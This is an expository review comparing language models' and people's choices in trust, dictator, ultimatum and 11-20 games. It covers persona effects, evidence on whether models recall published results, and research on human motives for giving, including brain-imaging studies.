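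A trustee that always returns half of what it receives passes the first two of these tests whatever the investor does. In one published example, a GPT-4 trustee returned $10.50 of $21 in one round and $12 of $24 in the next. The tests mostly detect consistent play, which may or may not involve taking the partner's behavior into account.

### Playing once and playing repeatedly

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to a partner. They used the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, since renamed Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The trustee could then return any number of their points, including their original 12. The models played single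 rounds, games of six rounds with the same partner, and a version in which a die roll could end the game early. The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment on testosterone.

The table shows average choices without a persona. For the six-round game, it includes only the first round. The one-shot return for Bard is calculated from the relative difference the paper reports.

| Player | Sent, one round | Sent, six rounds | Returned, one round | Returned, six rounds |
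|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About half | Over 60% | 17% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | About half | About half | 32% | 51% |
| Claude | About half | Over 60% | 23% | 21% |
| Bard | About half | About half | 27% | 17% |

As investors in a single round, the models sent close to the human average, though human choices varied about twice as much. As trustees, they returned more than people did. The returned shares look low because they are calculated from everything the trustee holds, including its own 12 points. If the investor sends 8, the trustee holds 36. Returning 8 points, or 22%, repays the investor, and returning 16 points, or 44%, makes the players equal. Equality never takes more than 50%, the share needed when the investor sends all 12 points. ChatGPT-4 returned 51% in the longer game, so on average it ended up with less than the investor.

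The models differed more from people in the longer game, mainly because people changed their play and the models mostly did not. People sent more and doubled the share they returned, which makes sense when a partner can reward or punish them in the next round. Compared with the single-round game, ChatGPT-4 and Bard sent about the same amount, and Claude and Bard returned no more. Claude sent more in the six-round game but not in the version with the die, although that version also rewards building trust.

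People also reacted more strongly than ChatGPT-4 or Claude to what their partners did. When a trustee's return rose by 10 percentage points, the investor sent about 14 points more in the next round. When an investor sent 10 points more, the trustee returned about 3 points more. For ChatGPT-4, both reactions were close to zero. As a trustee, Claude returned 1 point more when the investor sent 10 points more, but as an investor it sent about 2 points less after a more generous return.

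Persona prompts had a larger effect than the choice of model or game. In the single round, trustees told to be selfish returned 0% (Claude), 7% (ChatGPT-4) and 17% (Bard), while those told to be unselfish returned between 37 and 50%. In Ou and colleagues' human comparison, the people who were least generous in a separate dictator game returned 18%, and the most generous returned 20%. So the models exaggerated the difference between selfish and unselfish behaviour, at least compared with people who differ in how much they give. ChatGPT-4 sent 73% when told to be unselfish, close to the median of 70% for GPT-4 with Xie's personas, which supports the suspicion that those personas raised its transfers.

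Ou and colleagues' method may explain part of the failure to adapt. In each request, the model played both sides of 30 single-round games or five longer ones, after a conversation that explained the rules and corrected its mistakes. Writing both players' moves is a different task from answering a partner's move. Xie's players received the result of each round before choosing again, which is closer to the human experiment. But the two studies do not contradict each other, because a trustee that always returns the same share would look human by Xie's tests and unresponsive by Ou's.

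### Is sending half trust, habit or calculation?

An investor may send half because of positive expectations about the other person, because half is a familiar answer, or because the expected return makes it worthwhile. The arithmetic counts against the last of these. If the investor sends s dollars out of 10, the experimenter multiplies it by m, and the trustee returns a share r, the investor ends with

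10 − s + m·r·s = 10 + s(m·r − 1)

An investor who cares only about average earnings should send all $10 when m·r is above 1, because every dollar sent earns a profit, and nothing when it is below 1. Half is never the single best amount for this investor, although a more cautious investor might send part of the money to limit a possible loss.

In the experiments pooled by Johnson and Mislin, human trustees returned 37.2% of the tripled money on average. Each dollar sent therefore brought back about $1.12, so an investor who wanted to maximize average earnings would send everything. If the experimenter only doubled the money and trustees still returned 37.2%, each dollar would bring back about 74 cents, and the same investor would send nothing.

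| Reason for sending $5 | The money doubles instead of tripling | The partner has returned almost nothing before | A random device with the same poor record replaces the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of halving | Still $5 | Still $5 | Still $5 |
| Calculation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trust in the person | Probably less | Much less | May differ from the amount sent to the person |

*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models playing the investor mostly sent nothing, the whole budget, or a simple fraction such as half or a fifth. This gives some support to both calculation and habit, since a calculating player would send nothing or everything, but sending a half or a fifth looks more like following a rule of thumb.

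A model that calculates how much to send must also predict what share the trustee will return, and it should send nothing if it expects less than a third. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked 20 models to make this prediction. They showed each model five past exchanges, used its prediction to simulate five new ones, and repeated this 30 times so that the starting examples would stop affecting the result. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expected less than the human average. The models were predicting someone else's behaviour, as an investor must, but Yan and colleagues treat the predictions as a measure of the model's own trustworthiness. GPT-4.1's predictions did correlate with what it returned as a trustee.

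Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, compared forecasts with choices and varied the partner's record. They also trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented documents about people who use AI. The documents described users who mostly help others for one copy and users who mostly exploit others for another. The copies then played Xie's trust game as investors.

Neither a fixed habit nor a calculation of likely returns explains the models' choices. The copy trained on exploitative users sent a person 8 cents on average after ten exchanges in which that person had returned little, and $7.30 after ten generous ones. But it sent $7.19 to a random device that had returned just as little. Another participant received whatever the device did not return, so those transfers may have been partly gifts. If so, the 8 cents looks like a refusal to give to someone who had behaved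 badly.

Other results are harder to explain. The copy trained on helpful users sent nothing after three bad exchanges but $4.30 after ten, even though it had seen more evidence of bad behaviour. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with two copies of OLMo 3.1 32B, which expected to get back $12.60 and $13.20 if they sent the full $10. Both therefore expected a profit, but they sent an unfamiliar person only $3.40 and $1.10 respectively. Caution could explain why they held money back, but not why the more optimistic copy sent less.

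Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found a similar gap with personas. They asked models which kinds of people would send more money, then had the models play the game as those people. When the models forecast dollar amounts, the median rank correlation between forecast and play was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B but zero for Llama 3.1 8B.

No single explanation covers all the models. A rule of sending about half best explains the default play of the 2023 chatbots, because their transfers hardly depended on what partners returned. The retrained Qwen model reacted to its partner's record and to whether a person or a device controlled the return, which is closer to trust, but its choices were too erratic to show a stable attitude. The effect of changing the multiplier remains neglected. Xie, Ou, Kumar and their colleagues all tripled the money,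 so their results cannot show whether a model that sends half would send less if sending became a bad bargain.

### How people treat a partner who uses a model

People trust less when they know a model will decide for their partner. In an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, Dvorak and colleagues had 2,905 people in Britain play for real money, sometimes against the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT played on behalf of another participant, who received the earnings, so treating it badly took money from a person.

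Each player started with 5 units, and the investor could send 2, which became 6. 74% of investors sent the money when a person would decide how much to return, compared with 62% when ChatGPT would decide. Trustees returned an average of 2.55 units when the investor had chosen to trust them, and 2.35 when ChatGPT had made that choice. Adjusting ChatGPT to the other participant's stated preferences did not restore participants' willingness to cooperate. But when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to often delegate to ChatGPT.

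Some of this caution was justified. ChatGPT often trusted but returned little, unlike the later ChatGPT-4 that Ou and colleagues tested. Investors earned less on average when ChatGPT took over decisions at random. Participants could not have learned this during the experiment, because they received no feedback between games. They also chose to let ChatGPT make the investor's decision for them more than half the time.

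People judge a model's choices by similar standards to a person's, but more strictly. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how appropriate each way of dividing £10 was in a dictator game. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they believed others would approve of. They rated an equal split most appropriate, whether the choice was made by a person or by a model acting for one. But they usually rated the same division lower when a model chose it. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings were about 0.2 lower for an equal split and for a gift of £4, but not significantly lower for gifts of £8 or more.

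But people do not necessarily want a model to be as generous as possible with someone else's money. In a second experiment with 1,505 Americans, participants thought it more acceptable to refuse an ultimatum offer of more than half if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model represents. People might object for the same reason to a model trustee that returns more than an equal share, as ChatGPT-4 did in the six-round game, but the researchers did not ask about the trust game.

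## What do these games show about motives in people?

People's motives for fair choices were in doubt before language models played these games. When a person gives away $3 out of $10, the simplest explanation is that they want the recipient to have it, but they may also enjoy giving, believe that people ought to share, or want to avoid looking greedy. Any of these motives could lead to the same $3 gift, so experimenters have tried to tell them apart by changing details of the games that should not matter to someone who cares only about how much each player ends up with.

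### When dictators can also take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave students at the University of Maryland $5 each and the dictators another $5. Some dictators could only give money, while others could also take some of the recipient's $5. In one version, both players first earned their money by sorting charity mail for half an hour. A negative figure in the table means the dictator took money.

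| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $1.00 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $0 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | −$4.50 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both players worked | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $0 |

If dictators cared only about final payoffs, an option to take money would not stop them from giving. A dictator who gives $1 when the payoffs are $10 and $5 must prefer $9 and $6. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone with that preference likes $11 and $4, the result of taking $1, least of the three. Yet the share who gave fell by half when List added the option to take $1. His averages imply that about a fifth of dictators took the dollar and about 45% left the payoffs alone, up from 29% in the ordinary version. The size of the drop is uncertain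 because the ordinary version had only 24 dictators, but a 2008 study by Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect when dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

List suggests that players infer from their options what others expect of them. In the ordinary dictator game, an experimenter hands someone money and asks whether they would like to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish choice. When dictators can also take money from the other player, they can give nothing and still seem moderate. They may also infer from the option to take that they have a right to the whole sum.

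The students who worked for their money had the same possible payoffs as those who could take up to $5 of unearned money, but they behaved differently. Two thirds of those who worked neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. Respect for what the other person had earned fits this behavior better than selfishness or a wish for equal payoffs. A selfish dictator would have taken all $5, and one who wanted equal payoffs would not have kept twice as much as the other player.

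### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between taking $6 and giving the recipient $1, or splitting the money equally at $5 each. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but a coin flip determined whether the recipient's payoffs stayed the same or were swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. Among the pairs whose interests conflicted, only 37% of dictators chose B.

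A dictator who chooses B when all the payoffs are visible gives up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more, or 25 cents for each dollar. In the hidden version, a dictator who clicks and then picks the better option for the recipient earns $5.50 on average, and the recipient always gets $5. A dictator who chooses A without clicking earns $6, and the recipient gets $3 on average. On average, clicking therefore costs the dictator 50 cents and gives the recipient $2 more, which is again 25 cents for each dollar. Anyone who cared enough about the recipient to choose B when the payoffs were visible should also have clicked.

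Some people may not have clicked because it took effort or delayed their payment. To test this, Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. Opening either folder took the same effort, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% chose not to know, and all of them then chose A. When interests conflicted, 78% of dictators chose B if the payoffs were visible, compared with 22% if they were hidden. The study had only 27 dictators, so these percentages are based on very few people.

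Larger samples confirm the effect but make it look smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they had it, versus 37 points in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73% across 14 studies. That share fell sharply in one experiment when the default was to reveal the payoffs, and some studies found no effect. Some people may not have paid attention, so a failure to click does not always mean that someone wanted an excuse.

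In a study published in 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators leave a $10 game with $9. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third of dictators left. A selfish dictator would do better to stay and keep all $10, and a generous one could stay, keep $9 and give the recipient $1. Leaving makes sense only for someone who wants to avoid disappointing the recipient or having to refuse to share. When recipients would not have learned about the game in any case, almost no dictators gave up $1 to leave.

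### Rival explanations of giving

Economists use "pure altruism" to mean wanting the other person to be better off, whoever brings this about. James Andreoni called the pleasure people get from making their own contribution "warm glow". People may also follow a social norm, a shared understanding of what one ought to do, or give to look good to others or themselves. The table shows the behavior we would expect from each motive alone.

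| Reason for giving | Someone else gives the recipient the money first | The dictator can avoid learning who would suffer | The dictator can pay to leave unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | Gives less | Finds out | Stays |
| Pleasure in giving | Still gives | May avoid finding out | Stays |
| Following a norm | Depends on the norm | May avoid finding out | May leave |
| Looking good | Probably still gives | May avoid finding out | May leave |

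Most people probably have more than one of these motives, and the motives are hard to separate. For instance, a dictator who gets a warm glow from being generous may get it just by declining to take money, and then have less reason to give any. This could explain part of List's result.

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, offer the most precise version of the explanation based on norms. They assume that a player's utility from an action a is

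u(a) = V(π(a)) + γ · N(a)

Here π(a) is the player's own money from the action, V is the value they place on that money, and N(a) is how appropriate people consider the action to be, from −1 to 1. The weight γ (gamma) measures how much the player cares about acting appropriately. The formula does not include the recipient's payoff. The researchers measured N separately from behaviour by asking people who were not playing to rate each action and paying them for matching other people's ratings. Niszczota and Antoniou later applied this method to choices made by models.

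Krupka and Weber estimate that people will give up about $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. If that is the value of moving from −1 to 1 on the appropriateness scale, γ is 2.5 for a player who values each dollar equally. Suppose this player has $5 to share, and people rate giving nothing at −1 and giving $1 at −0.5. Giving nothing has a utility of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and giving $1 has a utility of 4 − 1.25 = 2.75, so the player gives the dollar. Suppose the player can also take $1 from the other person, and people now rate taking at −1, giving nothing at −0.4 and giving $1 at −0.2. The utilities become 3.5 for taking, 4 for giving nothing and 3.5 for giving $1, so the player gives nothing. These ratings are invented, but they show how adding an option can change what a person gives even if their values stay the same.

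Krupka and Weber found that people rated an equal split the most appropriate choice in every version of the dictator game they examined. Ratings of the other options varied between versions, and this accounted for most of the change in behaviour. However, the formula doesn't explain why people follow norms. Someone who gives because "one ought to share" may want to avoid guilt, fear disapproval, or believe that the recipient's welfare matters.

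A wish to impress other people cannot be the whole explanation, since Larson and Capra's dictators avoided information even though nobody could trace their choices. Vu and colleagues think that many people want to keep a good opinion of themselves. Knowing that one is in an experiment may also matter. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a blog post by the psychologist Robert Kurzban, describes a study in which people received casino chips and could give some to a stranger nearby. In the two conditions where people did not know they were in an experiment, none of the 60 gave any. Kurzban cautions that this is one study of one population. People rarely share a windfall with a bystander, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would help someone who seemed to need it.

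### Separating trust and reciprocity from generosity

The same problem affects experiments that compare two games and treat the difference as a motive, such as the three games that Cox (2004) ran at the University of Arizona. Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4 with his investors. About 60% of what these investors sent did not depend on a possible return. Trustees returned $4.94 on average after an investor had chosen to send them money, while players who received similar sums without an investor choosing to send them gave only $2.06. By this reckoning, about 40% of what trustees returned did not depend on reciprocity.

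The evidence for trust was stronger than the evidence for reciprocity. All three of Cox's tests showed a difference between the amounts investors sent (p = 0.01 in each). For the amounts returned, a comparison of averages gave a p-value of 0.018, but a comparison of whole distributions gave 0.219. This may help explain why Mayo and colleagues and Drucker and colleagues later replicated the trust result but not the reciprocity result.

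Cox's method assumes that each player brings the same preferences to all three games. One of his referees objected that the games might bring different fairness norms to mind, in which case the subtraction would mix a change in motive with a change in norm. List's results make that objection hard to dismiss. Another reason for caution comes from *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, in which Detemple (2024) asked people how they saw the two games. Their perceptions of the same game differed considerably, and were also affected by the order in which they played.

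Another referee pointed out that an investor may fear feeling betrayed. Someone might willingly give $5 to a player who cannot return it, but be angry if a player who could return it kept everything. This person might send less in the trust game, so the comparison would understate how much they trusted the other player.

### The case that social preferences are real

In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) review three decades of research and conclude that most people have social preferences and only a minority are purely selfish. Fehr helped devise the theory of inequality aversion, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that theory alone. Researchers have replicated the basic games dozens of times, sometimes with stakes of up to $10,000. Anonymous, single-round games also rule out the usual selfish reasons for kindness.

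Fehr and Charness argue that competition can make a fair-minded person act like a selfish one. This is their reply to critics who sometimes point out that people who share in the laboratory appear to behave selfishly in markets. In an ultimatum game where the proposer offers $1 out of $10, a responder whose α (envy) is 1 refuses, because accepting gives a utility of 1 − 8 = −7 and refusing gives zero. If there is a second responder who will certainly accept, the proposer still gets $9 when the first refuses, and the first responder's utility is 0 − 9 = −9, counting only the gap with the proposer. Accepting gives at least a chance of −7, so the first responder now accepts, as a selfish one would, even though the first responder's preferences have not changed.

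Some results are also consistent with concern for the other player. In the original study of hidden payoffs, more than half of the participants chose to find out how their choice would affect the other player. In List's experiment, some dictators left the recipient part of the money even when they could take it all.

These replies show that other people's payoffs affect what many people choose, but not that givers want the recipient to be better off for the recipient's sake. Fehr and Charness accept that the basic games are poor tools for identifying the exact properties of social preferences, and they treat concern for one's image as a separate influence. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define a social preference, since someone who shares to feel like a good person has one under a broad definition but not under a narrow one.

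### What brain activity adds

Brain imaging can show how people respond when they have no choice. In 2007 William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while some of the money went to a food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and others were voluntary. Compulsory transfers increased activity in parts of the brain that also respond when people receive money themselves, including the ventral striatum. The women could take no credit for these transfers, so the response fits pure altruism better than warm glow. Activity was higher still when they gave voluntarily, which fits warm glow. Women whose brains responded more strongly to the charity's gains than to their own also chose to give more often.

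In a 2003 study, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 responders in a $10 ultimatum game. The responders believed that some offers came from people and others from a computer, but the researchers had set the offers in advance. Unfair offers produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, a region that also responds to pain and disgust. This activity was stronger when the offer seemed to come from a person, and responders who showed more of it refused more often. Responders also refused more unfair offers from people than from the computer, where refusing punished nobody.

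It is tempting to conclude that disgust at the unfairness made people refuse. But the insula is active in many situations, so its activity is weak evidence of disgust. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described the problem as one of reverse inference, meaning reasoning backwards from brain activity to a mental state. How much the activity shows depends on how often it occurs without that state:

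P(disgust | activity) = P(activity | disgust) · P(disgust) / P(activity)

Suppose disgust is present in half of all cases, and the insula is active in 80% of cases with disgust and 30% of those without. The probability of disgust given insula activity is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. If the insula were active in 70% of cases without disgust, the probability would be only 53%, barely above the initial 50%. The same caution applies to Harbaugh's result, because the striatum responds to many things besides pleasure.

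Later reviews support the patterns of brain activity more firmly than the motives researchers inferred from them. Anthony Gabay and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of ultimatum game studies again found that unfair offers activate the insula. In 2019 Jo Cutler and Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn compared giving that could benefit the giver with giving that could not. Reward areas were active in both cases, so activity there does not by itself distinguish kindness from self-interest.

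### Judging an offer unfair and refusing it

Changing brain activity and then observing what people do gives stronger evidence of cause. Daria Knoch, Ernst Fehr and colleagues did this in 2006 with 52 men who played as responders. In some of the men, they used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in self-control. The others received the same treatment on the left side or a sham treatment.

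The men with disruption on the right accepted the lowest offer, 4 Swiss francs out of 20, about 45% of the time, compared with about 15% for those with disruption on the left and 9% for those given the sham treatment. Yet all three groups judged the low offers about equally unfair. The stimulation made no clear difference when the offers came from a computer, so it did not simply make the men accept any offer.

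Sanfey's team had also seen activity in this area and suggested that the area helped people pursue money by restraining an emotional urge to refuse. If so, disrupting it should have led to more refusals, but it led to fewer. Knoch and colleagues concluded that the area helps people resist the temptation of the money and act on their sense of fairness. The experiment is stronger evidence that the area affects refusal than of how it does so, since disrupting one area can affect others connected to it. Knoch's group found fewer refusals again in 2008 using a weak electric current, and in 2011 a team that included Knoch and Fehr repeated the result using magnetic pulses and brain scans. These replications are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because the teams overlapped.

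The result supports a distinction between judging something unfair and being moved to act on that judgment. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot express this distinction. From the choices alone, α would appear lower in the men with disruption on the right, as if they minded unfairness less, although their ratings had hardly changed. A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 may see nothing wrong with the offer, or may think it unfair and take the money anyway. Calling the offer unfair likewise doesn't show that a responder would give up $2 to refuse it.

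## Are models repeating answers learned from human text?

Language models learn from human writing, including research on these three games, so their answers may reproduce something that people wrote. This could happen in three ways, and each leads to different predictions. The model may recall a published experiment, along with its results or the game's textbook solution. It may predict what a typical person would choose and give that as its own answer. Or it may repeat what people say one ought to do, which is often not what they do.

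| What the model does | As a dictator | In a game nobody has written about |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls the published experiment | Gives what the literature reports, such as 28% | Has nothing to recall |
| Predicts a typical person | Gives nothing about a third of the time | Plays much as people do |
| Repeats what one ought to do | Gives half almost every time | Chooses what people would call appropriate |

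The dictator game distinguishes these claims fairly well. In Mei and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave half in all 30 sessions. About 36% of people in Engel's pooled experiments gave nothing, so if GPT-4 had picked its answers at random from that population, the chance of seeing no zero in 30 sessions would have been less than two in a million. GPT-4 was not choosing the most common human gift either, because its equal splits lost 34% of their comparisons with human choices, which could happen only if people chose some other gift more often.

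GPT-4's gifts match what people say one ought to do, since Krupka and Weber's raters judged an equal split the most appropriate choice. This doesn't explain GPT-4's behavior as a responder, because few people would say that one ought to accept $1 out of $100, though a selfish player in an economics textbook would accept it. A model may therefore repeat a norm in one role and economic theory in another.

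### What GPT-4 gives, and what it expects people to give

If a model answers as a typical person would, its own choices should match the ones it predicts for people. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 dictator experiments from 38 articles, covering 12 countries. They gave each set of instructions to a chatbot and asked how 1,000 people in the country where the experiment was run would choose. The main results are for GPT-4, because Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing often misunderstood the task.

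The table compares its forecasts with what people did, and also shows how much GPT-4 itself gave in Mei and colleagues' test. The averages in the first two columns cover 94 standard dictator games, and the shares cover the 41 with detailed results.

| Gift | People | GPT-4's forecast of people | GPT-4's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% | 100% |
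| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Average gift | 30.6% of the sum | 42.4% of the sum | 50% of the sum |

GPT-4 predicted that more than a fifth of people would keep everything, but it never did so itself. This is good evidence that its gifts were not simply predictions of human behaviour. However, the comparison combines two studies with different prompts, and the predictions varied with the instructions. In one published example, GPT-4 predicted that 350 of 1,000 Americans would split ten $1 bills equally and 200 would keep them all. In that case, a model that always made the choice it predicted to be most common would also have given half.

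The forecasts are also evidence against recall. GPT-4 predicted experiments from before its 2021 training cutoff no more accurately than later ones. Its average forecast was 42%, even though Engel's average of 28% had been published in 2011.

GPT-4 did seem to have learned some general patterns. It correctly predicted that fewer dictators would give when they could also take money from the recipient. But it predicted that they would give 17.6% on average, whereas they actually took 16.7%. In another set of games, dictators could give either everything or nothing, and only the verb describing the choice changed. GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would be most generous when the selfish option was called stealing. However, it predicted that 55% would refrain, and only 29% did. When the generous option was to "boost" the other player, it predicted that 36.8% would choose it, but only 5% did.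 In each case it overestimated people's generosity. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the training text or later training with human ratings may be the cause.

### A game that models could not recite

If models play well-known games by recalling them, they should do worse in a similar but less familiar game. Gao, Burtch and colleagues tested this in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) with the 11-20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. The game measures how many steps ahead a player thinks and has little to do with fairness.

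Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 guarantees the most money. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The table shows what Arad and Rubinstein's 108 participants chose. The last column is the request plus 20 times the share of people who asked for one shekel more.

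| Request | Share of people | Average earnings against these people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 13% | Less than 16 |

The most common human request, 17, was also the most profitable. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models from the GPT, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families in early 2024. Most models usually asked for 19 or 20. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time, which would have earned hardly more than the guaranteed 20. GPT-3.5's answers were instead spread more widely than people's. All eight models differed significantly from the human distribution, and larger models were not reliably closer to it than smaller ones.

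Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models answer more like people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or saying that the answer was important to the user's career did not help in most cases. Giving the models personas based on the demographic details of 143 real Americans did not help either. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly gave answers close to them. The language used could also change the choice. GPT-4 asked for 19 in English but almost always for 20 in Chinese.

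Next, they gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to Arad and Rubinstein's article, which reports the human results. Both models' answers moved closer to people's but still differed significantly from them. This bears on the recall claim because access to the published findings was not enough for the models to reproduce them. Even if a model has read that 32% of people chose 17 and 30% chose 18, it must still choose one number each time it plays.

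Further training on human answers had mixed results. After GPT-4o was trained on a reconstruction of the 108 original choices and the reasons for them, its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones. GPT-3.5's answers still differed after the same training. Gao and colleagues think that GPT-4o had only learned to imitate its examples, and they did not test whether the improvement carried over to other games. They also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human choices from psychology experiments. Its answers in this game were varied but still did not match people's.

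Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recite the rules of the 11-20 game and the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. The models recited the beauty contest's rules correctly 75 to 100% of the time. Only Claude 3 Sonnet ever recited the 11-20 game's rules correctly, in 2.9% of attempts. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as many steps ahead as people in the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that human-like play in classic games may come from memorisation.

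The contrast between the two games is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Some models misunderstood the 11-20 game. Claude 3 Opus sometimes wrote that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel *more*, and at other times justified asking for 20 as the fair choice. Models may therefore have played badly because they misread the rules or favoured fair choices, and not only because they had no answer to recall. Gao and colleagues also did not ask the models to recite the ultimatum, dictator or trust game. Models very probably could recite those rules too, but that would not show that they use the published results when they play.

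The size of the gap between models and people depends on the version of the game. In one variant, every request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels, plus the bonus for undercutting by one. Gao and colleagues report that people's choices did not change significantly in this version, but in the original figures, the share of people choosing 19 rose from 12% to 40%, making it the most common choice. GPT-4 kept asking for 19, so its choices looked closer to people's than they had before.

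### Does recognising a game explain the choice?

A stronger version of the argument is that no experiment on a familiar game can rule out copying. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make this case in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, which responds to a study of the naming game. In that game, pairs of models picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. After many rounds with changing partners, whole populations settled on one name, and the researchers described this as a convention that had emerged spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg reply that the models may have learned from the literature how such games usually end. That would be data leakage, meaning that the test includes material the models saw in training.

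Researchers tested whether models were repeating learned answers by describing the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asking whether it resembled anything in social science. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Fewer correctly predicted that the whole group would converge.

The same argument applies to an equal split in the dictator game. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them makes the evidence more likely:

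new odds = old odds × P(equal split | concern) / P(equal split | copying)

If the model has a 0.9 probability of giving half under either explanation, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the odds between the explanations stay the same however often it gives half. Researchers therefore have to find a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, but acknowledge that it is hard to do this and still study something interesting about people.

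Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered the criticism of their study in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They point out that recognising a game does not prove that a model relies on what it has read about it. When they asked models about the set-up, every answer described a game between two players, not a large population. If each pair had rigidly stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have agreed on one. A small group of players committed to another name could also overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the models were following a script. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned an agreed name even without such a group.

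These are good reasons to think that more than recall was involved in the naming game, but they don't help much with the games about dividing money. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game partly because the literature doesn't show which name will win. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, where the human result is well established. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models about their ultimatum choices, and the replies from most models attributed those choices to the existing literature. Cook and colleagues also found references to the literature in their models' written reasoning, although Araujo and Uhlig doubt that the models in their study copied published results. A model's account of its own choice is weak evidence for or against recall.

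Barrie and Törnberg add that research influences people too, citing a finding that economics students are more likely to reach the outcomes that theory predicts. Trustees in Berg's experiment also returned more after reading how earlier pairs had played. Reading about a game can change how people play it, but this doesn't show that they have no motives of their own. We should be just as cautious about drawing that conclusion for models.

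### The defence of learned answers

Horton and colleagues, who use models to simulate people, argue that learning from the literature is not in itself a defect. They compare two students preparing for a game theory exam. The weaker student memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and gives that answer even when the question has changed and the answer is wrong. The better student memorises what an equilibrium is (a set of choices in which each player responds as well as possible to the others) and can then solve games with new payoffs. Horton and colleagues think that models often resemble the better student. They also cite their own dictator game results, in which models chose less like people than they would have by simply repeating what they had read.

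Horton and colleagues tested their view with a well-known survey question from 1986, in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of people called this unfair. When the researchers gave GPT-4 personas with different political views, right-leaning personas objected less to the increase. The pattern held when they replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and when they asked GPT-4 to invent cases where it would fail. It was less clear when they translated the question into ten languages. GPT-4 was evidently not just repeating answers to the shovel question. However, the link between political views and attitudes to prices is so common in human writing that applying it to bread is only a small step.

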